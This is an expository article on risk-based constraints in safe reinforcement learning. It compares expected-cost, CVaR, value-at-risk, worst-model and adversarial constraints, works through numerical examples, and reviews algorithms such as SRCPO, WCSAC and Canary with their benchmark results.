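# Risk-based constraints in safe reinforcement learning: tail risk, model uncertainty and worst-case scenarios

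## What does a limit on average cost leave uncontrolled?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a delivery robot, its position, speed and surroundings), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly at random. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward in an episode.

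Safe reinforcement learning uses a cost, in addition to the reward, to measure harm. For example, the cost might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Most methods require the total cost per episode, averaged over episodes, to stay within a fixed budget. Risk-based constraints replace that average with something stricter. Some limit the cost of the worst episodes, some account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and some must hold even when an opponent chooses disturbances to do damage.

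### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. Routledge, the book's publisher, describes a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under set limits, with network delay and throughput among the examples. In the version that safe reinforcement learning uses, a CMDP consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, a distribution of starting states, a maximum episode length and a budget $d$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode then has a total reward $R = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ and an episode cost $C = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$, both of them random, and the problem is

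$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d .$$

The inequality is the expected-cost constraint. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) still called this formulation "the standard CMDP program". Many papers also discount later rewards and costs by powers of a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

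A limit on average cost became the standard with good reason, since it lets a designer specify the safety requirement directly. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argued for constraints over the older practice of subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. A designer who picks a penalty cannot tell beforehand what level of safety it will produce. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

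That is an argument for having a constraint, and it would serve a limit on the worst episodes equally well. The case for putting the limit on the *average* is mathematical. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ of an episode. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) calls this the occupancy measure, and the expected episode cost is a plain weighted sum of it:

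$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_h \sum_{s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c(s,a) .$$

The expected reward has the same form. The rules that make $q$ a possible pattern of visits are linear too: as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) writes them, no entry may be negative, and the visits to a state at step $h$ must equal the flow into it from step $h-1$,

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') .$$

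The whole problem is therefore a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem for which reliable solvers have existed for decades. In the solution, dividing an action's visits in a state by all visits to that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) spells out this step for the discounted case.

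$J_C$ is also easy to estimate. The average cost over a batch of test episodes is an unbiased estimate, and every episode contributes to it. With 100 episodes, an estimate of the average cost over the worst tenth averages only ten of them.

The weighted sum adds up visits to costly states, so it is the same whether those visits are spread over all episodes or concentrated in a few.

### The multiplier method

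A linear programme needs a list of all states, and a robot with cameras and joint sensors has no such list. The usual method for large problems folds the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr) .$$

Training alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the agent improves its policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, because expectations add, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this fit with ordinary value functions as a reason for the popularity of expected cost. Then the algorithm estimates the current average cost $\hat J_C$ from recent episodes and adjusts the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

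$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr) .$$

$\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over budget, giving harm more weight in the next round, and falls when the average is under budget. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) provides theoretical support for this procedure by proving that, for certain classes of CMDP, the linear programme and its dual, whose unknowns include the multipliers, have the same optimal value. That assurance is lost with neural networks, and the method can miss even its target for average cost.

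In practice, adding a multiplier controls average cost fairly well but reduces reward. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated robot tasks and scored them relative to PPO, a common algorithm with no constraint. PPO with a multiplier cut the excess over the cost limit to 2.6% of the unconstrained level, but it also cut reward to 24%. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes its penalty at every update, kept 78% of the reward but left 59% of the excess.

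Everything the multiplier update takes from the episodes is the single number $\hat J_C - d$.

### Same average, different episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a small example of what can go wrong. The budget is 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each. The mean is

$$\frac{90 \times 0 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 10 ,$$

so the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

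A second policy costs exactly 10 in every episode, so it never exceeds the budget. The multiplier update uses $10 - 25 = -15$ for both policies and lowers the weight on harm in both cases. A measure of the bad episodes would distinguish them. CVaR at level 0.1, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, is 100 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

An expected-cost constraint limits extreme episodes, but only loosely. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(C \ge x) \le d/x$ for any policy whose expected cost is at most $d$. With $d = 25$, a quarter of all episodes may have a cost of 100. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1, so a policy could break the limit at every step of one episode in forty and still satisfy the constraint.

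Optimisation does not steer away from such policies either. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, point out that between two policies within budget, the expected-cost criterion selects the one with the higher reward, no matter how much more its costs vary. It can therefore select a policy that cuts a corner for more reward and occasionally causes a pile-up, because the uneventful episodes keep the average cost within budget. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same objection.

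Whether this is a defect depends on what the cost represents. Battery drain, motor wear and network delay accumulate over many episodes, so their long-run average is close to what an operator cares about. Much of the early CMDP work dealt with costs of this kind. An average is less suitable for injuries, because trips without an accident don't offset the harm to someone hit on another trip.

A limit on average cost can also control the probability of entering an unsafe state, provided that the budget is tiny and the designer accepts some needless caution. Let the cost be 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the two kinds of limit. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe,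 whereas a budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such a cost for humanoid and aerial robots, and notes that the converse does not hold. A policy that spends 20 steps in unsafe states in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, meets the 5% limit, but its expected count of 0.2 is four times the budget of 0.05.

The phrase "safe with high probability" can mislead, because it may refer only to a limit on expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a limit holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where the probability is over the randomness of the learning process. The paper states that this does not bound the cost of every realised trajectory.

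### An average under one assumed model

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$ depends on the transition probabilities $P$, which the agent rarely knows, so it uses a simulator or a model learned from recorded data instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the natural approach with a finite dataset as averaging the observed transitions into one estimate $\hat P$ and planning as if it were correct. The agent then satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}[C] \le d$, but the constraint that matters is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[C] \le d$, which uses the true $P$.

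As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the distance between the two for policies trained in simulation. Leaving out their averaging over simulator settings, the bound reads

$$\underbrace{J_C(\pi; P)}_{\text{real cost}} \;\le\; \underbrace{J_C(\pi; \hat P)}_{\text{simulated cost}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D(\hat P, P)\bigr] ,$$

where $D$ measures how far the simulator's prediction of the next state lies from reality, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, and $L$ is how steeply future cost can change from one state to a neighbouring one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction equals $99L$, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the total. The errors tend to be largest where data are scarce: learned models are typically unreliable outside the data that trained them, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement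 Learning* (2026) notes.

This kind of ignorance differs from not knowing how the next episode will turn out. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data would not remove, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of each. Nobody can know whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up.

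The same contrast arises for a robot that crosses one wet ramp per episode, where a slip costs 200 and the budget is again 25. Suppose the robot has slipped on 2,000 of 20,000 crossings. The slip rate is 10%, give or take a fraction of a percentage point, and the mean cost is about 20. Another 20,000 crossings would not help predict whether the robot will slip on its next crossing, because that uncertainty is aleatoric.

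Suppose instead that the robot has crossed 20 times and never slipped. The estimated slip rate and mean cost are then both zero. But a ramp with a true slip rate of 13.9% would still give 20 clean crossings in a row 5% of the time, and its mean cost would be 27.8, which is over the budget. This uncertainty is epistemic, so more crossings reduce it. After 200 clean crossings, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the slip rate and about 3 on the mean cost.

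The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the ramp example suggests. If the robot had a moisture sensor, some of the "random" slips would become predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman noted that adding a feature can resolve uncertainty that had seemed irreducible, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and objects to defining epistemic uncertainty by reducibility. For safe reinforcement learning, it is enough to treat uncertainty as reducible if more experience of the same environment through the same sensors would reduce it.

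### Four constraints

The two omissions need separate fixes. A limit on the cost of the worst episodes doesn't protect against a wrong model. In the model that the robot built from 20 clean crossings, even the worst tenth of episodes has zero cost. A limit on expected cost still averages over episodes, even if it must hold under every plausible model. If the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred also satisfies this limit.

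Papers on tail risk and papers on model uncertainty both use the term "worst case", but with different meanings. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues, limits the worst outcomes under one model. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), the worst case is the least favourable model in a set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) has several constraints and requires each to hold under the model that is worst for it. A third meaning is the worst behaviour of an adversary, an opponent optimised to choose disturbances or dynamics that raise the agent's cost.

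In the table, $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes that counts as the tail, $\delta$ is a permitted probability, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models consistent with the data, and $\nu$ is the adversary's strategy.

| Constraint | Formula | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[C] \le d$ | Too much harm in total over many episodes |
| Tail | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, or $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$ | A minority of episodes far over budget, hidden by many cheap ones |
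| Worst model | $\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[C] \le d$ | A policy that meets the budget in the estimated model and breaks it in the real environment |
| Adversary | $\max_{\nu} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[C] \le d$ | Harm from a disturbance, or a run of them, that ordinary training episodes seldom contain |

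## How can a constraint bound the worst outcomes?

For a tail constraint, the worst case means the episodes with the worst outcomes under a single model. Such episodes can occur even if the model is right.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The most direct tail constraint caps the probability of going over budget, $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$. It suits cases where the harm lies in crossing a line. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, mention margin calls in finance and, in robotics, actions that destroy a component. The usual name, value-at-risk constraint, comes from an equivalent form. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed,

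$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : \Pr(C > x) \le \alpha\} ,$$

and capping the probability at $\delta$ is the same as requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C) \le d$.

This constraint does not depend on how far over budget the bad episodes go. In the earlier example, 90 episodes in 100 have a cost of 0, the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, and the budget is 25. One episode in ten is over budget, so the policy satisfies the constraint at $\delta = 0.1$ and violates it at $\delta = 0.05$. Neither result would change if the bad episodes had a cost of 10,000 each.

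CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, does respond to the size of the overrun. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published the formula that makes it practical to optimise in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Bigl\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - z)^+\bigr] \Bigr\} ,$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expression in braces takes a threshold $z$ and adds the expected excess above it, scaled up by $1/\alpha$. Raising $z$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes $\Pr(C > z)/\alpha$ off the second. The two effects cancel when a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed $z$, so the best threshold is the value at risk.

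For the 90/10 policy and any $z$ between 0 and 100, the expression equals $z + (0.1/\alpha)(100 - z)$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ this is $50 + z/2$, which is smallest at $z = 0$ and gives a CVaR of 50. This is correct because the worst 20 episodes in every 100 are ten with a cost of 100 and ten with a cost of 0, so their average cost is 50. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the expression equals 100 for every $z$ in this range, so the CVaR is 100.

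Yang and colleagues use a simpler definition, the mean of all costs at or above the value at risk. It agrees with the formula when costs have a continuous distribution, but not in this example. The value at risk at level 0.1 is zero, so the tail includes every episode and the mean is 10.

CVaR is a minimum over thresholds $z$, so any threshold gives an upper bound on it. An algorithm can therefore search for the policy and the threshold together, and a badly chosen threshold can only make the constraint stricter. CVaR is also at least as large as the value at risk, so a policy with $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le d$ exceeds the budget $d$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes.

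### The adversary inside CVaR

CVaR has a second formula, its dual form, which connects the worst outcomes under one model to adversarial scenarios. Imagine an adversary who can make some outcomes more likely and others less likely. The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $w$, which may be at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. CVaR is the highest expected cost that the adversary can reach:

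$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{w} \bigl\{ \mathbb{E}[w\,C] \; : \; 0 \le w \le 1/\alpha, \;\; \mathbb{E}[w] = 1 \bigr\} .$$

In the 90/10 example, the adversary produces the same expected costs as the first formula. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it can multiply probabilities by up to 10, which raises the share of costly episodes from 10% to 100% and the expected cost to 100. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the largest factor is 5, so the share of costly episodes rises to 50% and the expected cost is 50.

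The proof takes two lines. For any permitted $w$ and any threshold $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wC] = z + \mathbb{E}[w(C - z)] \le z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-z)^+\bigr] ,$$

so no adversary can beat the smallest value of the right-hand side, which is CVaR. An adversary who puts the full factor $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and zero on the rest, reaches it.

The choice of $\alpha$ thus sets the adversary's strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the factor cannot exceed 1 anywhere, so the adversary cannot change the probabilities and the constraint is the ordinary constraint on expected cost. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the adversary can move almost all the probability onto the highest-cost episodes.

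This limit applies to the whole episode. The adversary can change the probabilities of starting states, transitions and the policy's own random choices, but the factors along any one path must multiply to at most $1/\alpha$. An adversary that could apply a factor of 10 at each of 1,000 steps would be far stronger. The CVaR adversary also cannot introduce an accident to which the model assigns zero probability, because zero multiplied by 10 is still zero.

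### Why the agent must remember its costs

Expected cost is convenient for learning because it splits into steps. The expected cost from a state equals the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost from the state after it, and cost critics learn by enforcing that equation on one transition at a time. CVaR doesn't split this way. Suppose each of two steps independently costs 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR of each step is 100, and the two add up to 200. But both steps incur the cost in only 1% of episodes, so the worst 10% of episodes consists of that 1% at a cost of 200 and another 9% at a cost of 100. The CVaR of the total cost is their average, 110.

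A deeper obstacle is that the right action can depend on costs the agent has already incurred. Suppose the threshold is $z = 25$ and a robot reaches a doorway where a shortcut has a 10% chance of costing 20, with no other costs to follow. If the robot has incurred no cost, the total cannot exceed 25, so the shortcut adds nothing to the expected excess. If it has already incurred 25, the same shortcut adds $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. A policy based only on the robot's position has to treat the two cases alike.

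The repair is to make the accumulated cost $y_t$ part of the state. It starts at zero and grows by $y_{t+1} = y_t + c_t$. For a fixed threshold $z \ge 0$, the algorithm then charges each step only for the part of its cost that lies above the threshold,

$$(y_{t+1} - z)^+ - (y_t - z)^+ ,$$

and these charges add up to $(C - z)^+$ over the episode. What remains is an expected-cost problem on a larger state space, with an outer search for the best $z$.

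Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, build their algorithm, spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation (SRCPO), on this two-level structure. They limit the discounted total cost of an episode, so their enlarged state holds the accumulated discounted cost and the current power of $\gamma$. Their constraint can use any spectral risk measure, a family that includes CVaR:

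$$\int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\, w(u)\, du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed, and the weight $w(u)$ never decreases and integrates to 1. These weights are the adversary's factors, with episodes lined up from cheapest to costliest. CVaR gives zero weight to all but the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the same weight $1/\alpha$ to everything within it. A weight such as $4u^3$ rises smoothly, so that the very worst episodes count most. It gives the 90/10 policy a risk of 34, against a CVaR of 40 for the worst quarter.

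SRCPO approximates the weight curve by a step function, and each step adds one threshold like $z$. The approximation error is inversely proportional to the number of steps. The inner level improves the policy for given thresholds. Its updates mainly raise reward while the constraints hold, and mainly lower whichever risk is too high when a constraint fails. The outer level chooses the thresholds. Because this problem may have many local optima, SRCPO keeps a probability distribution over thresholds instead of following a gradient, and shifts the distribution towards thresholds whose policies earn the most reward after a penalty for violations.

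Kim and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to an optimal policy, and they believe this is the first such guarantee for risk-constrained reinforcement learning. The proof covers only problems with finitely many enlarged states, actions and thresholds, so the accumulated cost must be rounded to a finite set of values.

The main SRCPO experiments constrained the CVaR of the worst 25% of outcomes. In four tasks, a simulated point or car robot drove to a goal or pressed a button, with a cost for collisions. In the other two, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to follow a target speed under constraints on body balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. Over five training runs per task, SRCPO earned the highest reward in all six tasks among the methods whose cost rates stayed below the thresholds.

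These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear to be. To compare all methods fairly, Kim and colleagues ran SRCPO with policy and critic networks that received only the original state, without the accumulated cost that the proof relies on. The training curves also show cost rates averaged over episodes, not the average of the worst quarter. A smaller study of the goal task measured the tail over 500 episodes per trained policy. With settings chosen to give similar cost rates, CVaR left a wider gap between the median episode and the 99th percentile than did two measures that put more weight on the most extreme episodes.

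### Limits on future cost and on single steps

Other algorithms avoid the need for memory by limiting something other than the episode's total cost. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), by Yang and colleagues, limits the CVaR of the discounted future cost from the states the agent visits. Its cost critic estimates a distribution of future cost for each state and action, which WCSAC uses to compute a risk estimate $\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)$. It then applies the multiplier method with $\Gamma_\alpha$, averaged over stored experience, in place of the expected cost. An entropy term, which measures how random the policy's actions are, keeps the policy exploring.

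The budget has to change too, because future cost is discounted. Yang and colleagues assume that cost accrues evenly over an episode of $T$ steps and replace the budget $d$ with $d(1-\gamma^T)/((1-\gamma)T)$, which turns a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps into 2.5 when $\gamma = 0.99$. They admit that this assumption is not strictly correct. They also treat every stored state as a starting state, which they argue is valid under strong discounting or in very long episodes, and works well in practice elsewhere.

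Averaging risk over states can hide the tail that the constraint should limit. Suppose that in the 90/10 example the starting state fully determines the cost, which is 0 for nine starts in ten and 100 for the tenth. The CVaR is then 0 from the good starts and 100 from the bad one, so the average over starts is 10, whereas the CVaR of the episode cost at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100.

Kim and colleagues say this underestimate probably explains their results in the four goal and button tasks, where their version of WCSAC earned the highest reward of all the methods but had cost rates above the thresholds.

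Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, limit single steps. Let $v(s,a)$ be the cost of one step, or a graded quantity such as speed. Their constraint is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(v) \le c$, where the outcomes are all the states and actions that the policy visits, with later steps counting less because of discounting. Optimized certainty equivalents are the risk measures that result from replacing the scaled excess in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with another function $g$:

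$$\rho(v) = \min_z \bigl\{ z + \mathbb{E}[g(v - z)] \bigr\} .$$

CVaR is the case $g(x) = (x)^+/\alpha$.

The step-by-step form is much easier to solve because, with the threshold $z$ fixed, each step has the modified cost $z + (v(s,a) - z)^+/\alpha$, which depends only on the current state and action. Any ordinary algorithm can handle it without tracking past costs. Lee and colleagues use PPO for the policy and small gradient steps for the threshold and the multiplier. They prove that the multiplier method then solves the original problem exactly, provided that for every threshold near the best one, some policy stays strictly within the limit. Another advantage, in their view, is that with a small $\alpha$ the constraint gives rare and severe steps late in an episode more weight than a discounted total would.

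But the two policies from the opening example are equivalent under a limit on single steps. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. The first policy has 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, and the second has 10 in every episode. Without discounting, 1% of steps are unsafe under both policies, so the per-step CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.1 for both.

When each step costs either 0 or 1, the per-step CVaR is the share of unsafe steps divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. Constraining it is then the same as constraining the expected cost with a rescaled budget. The two constraints differ only when unsafe steps vary in severity, as when a robot's speed on contact matters as well as the contact itself.

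Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of cost, always applying the constraint to the worst 30% of outcomes. In four navigation tasks, the cost of each step was 0 or 1 and the limit was zero. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO without constraint | Cost, per-step CVaR | Reward, PPO without constraint | Reward, per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
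| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Eliminating every violation is a strong result, although it reduced the reward on the button task by almost 90%. But it is weak evidence about CVaR, because when costs cannot be negative, the average of the worst 30% is zero only if the cost is always zero. An expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero would also require that.

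The other tests, with four simulated walking and swimming robots, are more informative because speed varies by degree. The speed limit was half the top speed of an unconstrained agent, and random noise disturbed every action. The learned threshold settled close to the speed that the fastest 30% of steps exceeded, as the theory predicts.

### Gaussian and quantile critics

Whatever quantity a constraint limits, an algorithm must estimate its tail from data, and the tail holds few data. The first version of WCSAC avoids the problem by assuming a bell curve. One network learns the mean $\mu$ of the future cost and another its variance $\sigma^2$, both through step-by-step equations, and the CVaR of a Gaussian follows from the two:

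$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\,\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr) ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations.

The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula puts its CVaR at 63 when the true value is 100. The constraint would still reject the policy with a budget of 25, but would wrongly accept it with a budget of 70. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. For the worst half of episodes, it gives 34 when the true value is 20, so the constraint would wrongly reject the policy with a budget of 25.

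Yang and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it is simple, has a closed formula, and adds only a variance estimate to the usual cost critic. They acknowledge that it may underestimate the tail. Their second version replaces the Gaussian with a quantile critic, a network that receives a fraction $u$ and returns the cost that a share $u$ of outcomes do not exceed. Averaging its output over random values of $u$ between $1-\alpha$ and 1 gives an estimate of CVaR for any shape of distribution. However, the smoothed loss function that makes this critic easier to train can bias the estimated quantiles.

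Yang and colleagues first compared the critics in a toy game about spies, in which bolder missions yield more information but leave more traces. In one variant, a spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent terms and is close to Gaussian. Both critics kept the CVaR of the worst tenth below the budget of 25. In the other variant, spies who perform poorly in their first five missions retire early, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. The quantile critic stayed within the budget of 15 at every value of $\alpha$ they tried. The Gaussian critic stayed within it only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.7, and exceeded it by more as $\alpha$ fell.

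The main experiments used three robot tasks, with ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes. On the simplest task, which had one fixed hazard, both critics met the constraint on the average cost of the worst 50% of test episodes ("worst half" in the table). Their results differed sharply on the other two tasks, which each had a budget of 25.

| Method | PointGoal: reward | mean cost | worst half | CarButton: reward | mean cost | worst half |
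|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Gaussian critic, $\alpha = 1$ | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Gaussian critic, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile critic, $\alpha = 1$ | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Quantile critic, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

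Only the quantile critic with $\alpha = 0.5$ kept the worst half within budget on both tasks. On PointGoal it earned 40% less reward than the same critic with a limit on the mean.

The shape of the bell curve cannot fully explain the Gaussian critic's failure, because at $\alpha = 1$ the constraint uses only the mean, and the mean cost was still far over budget. Yang and colleagues observed that the multiplier soon settled at a small value in these runs, as if the policy were already safe, so the critic's cost estimates were too low from the start.

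The worst half of outcomes is also a broad definition of the tail. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average up to five times as much as the worst half. With the quantile critic's figure of 22.60 on PointGoal, the worst tenth could therefore average up to 113.

### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess also work from the mean and variance, but they assume nothing about the distribution's shape. Their algorithm, Canary, limits the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds the budget, and bounds that probability with Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution whose mean $\mu$ lies below $d$,

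$$\Pr(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d - \mu)^2} .$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ gives the constraint that Canary enforces, together with $\mu \le d$:

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\Bigr)\sigma^2 \le (d - \mu)^2 .$$

At $\delta = 0.02$, the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the budget.

For the 90/10 policy the bound is $900/(900 + 225) = 0.8$, eight times the true probability of 0.1. With a budget of 100, the bound for the same policy is $900/(900 + 8100) = 0.1$, which equals the true probability. The inequality must hold for every distribution with a given mean and variance, and none of those distributions has a higher probability of reaching a budget of 100 than the 90/10 policy. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for all distributions.

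A second adversary can choose the shape of the distribution but not its mean or variance. Tangri and Calliess note that the Cantelli constraint is equivalent to limiting the highest CVaR of any distribution with that mean and variance. Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint at the same level, and so also meets the limit on the probability of going over budget.

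The variance depends on $C^2$, which looks as hard to split into steps as CVaR. The accumulated cost solves the problem again:

$$C^2 = \sum_t \bigl(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\bigr) .$$

If an episode has costs of 3 and then 4, the terms are 9 and $16 + 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 40$, which add up to 49, the square of the total cost. With $y_t$ in the state, a cost critic can learn the expected squared total as usual. Canary then updates the policy in small steps, as Constrained Policy Optimization does, with a theoretical bound on how far the policy can violate the constraint after each step. The bound doesn't account for errors in estimating costs from samples.

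The main reason for accepting such a loose inequality is the noise in the alternatives. Tangri and Calliess compare estimators by their relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. With $N$ episodes, it is proportional to

- $1/(pN)$ for counting the episodes over budget, where $p$ is the probability of going over,
- $1/(\alpha N)$ for CVaR, and
- $1/(fN)$ for the Cantelli constraint, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost at all.

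With 1,000 episodes and a permitted probability of 2%, the CVaR estimate uses only about 20 episodes. If every episode has some cost, the mean and variance estimates use all 1,000. A stricter limit makes the first two estimators noisier but doesn't affect the third. The same is true of the gradients used to train the policy.

The advantage disappears when costs are rare. In the 90/10 example, only a tenth of the episodes have any cost, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the Cantelli and CVaR estimates depend on the same ten episodes in every hundred. The result also assumes that costs do not vary too much among the costly episodes. The accuracy of a variance estimate depends on fourth powers of the cost, so a few very large values can make it unreliable.

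Tangri and Calliess tested the algorithms on three tasks, with a permitted probability of 2% and 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run fast on a limited battery (budget 150). In PointGoal, a robot steers around hazards (budget 100). IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles (budget 5.5). The table shows the percentage of episodes over budget and the reward, averaged over the second half of training.

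| Method | EcoAnt: over budget | reward | PointGoal: over budget | reward | IcyLake: over budget | reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CVaR constraint (CVaR-CPO) | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Counting episodes over budget (CPO) | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| PPO without constraint | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

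Canary met the 2% limit in all its runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of its runs on each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO met it in 87% of runs on PointGoal, 53% on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt. A policy that satisfied the CVaR constraint would be over budget in at most 2% of episodes, so CVaR-CPO's 3.8% on EcoAnt means that training did not satisfy the constraint, as one would expect with a noisy estimate.

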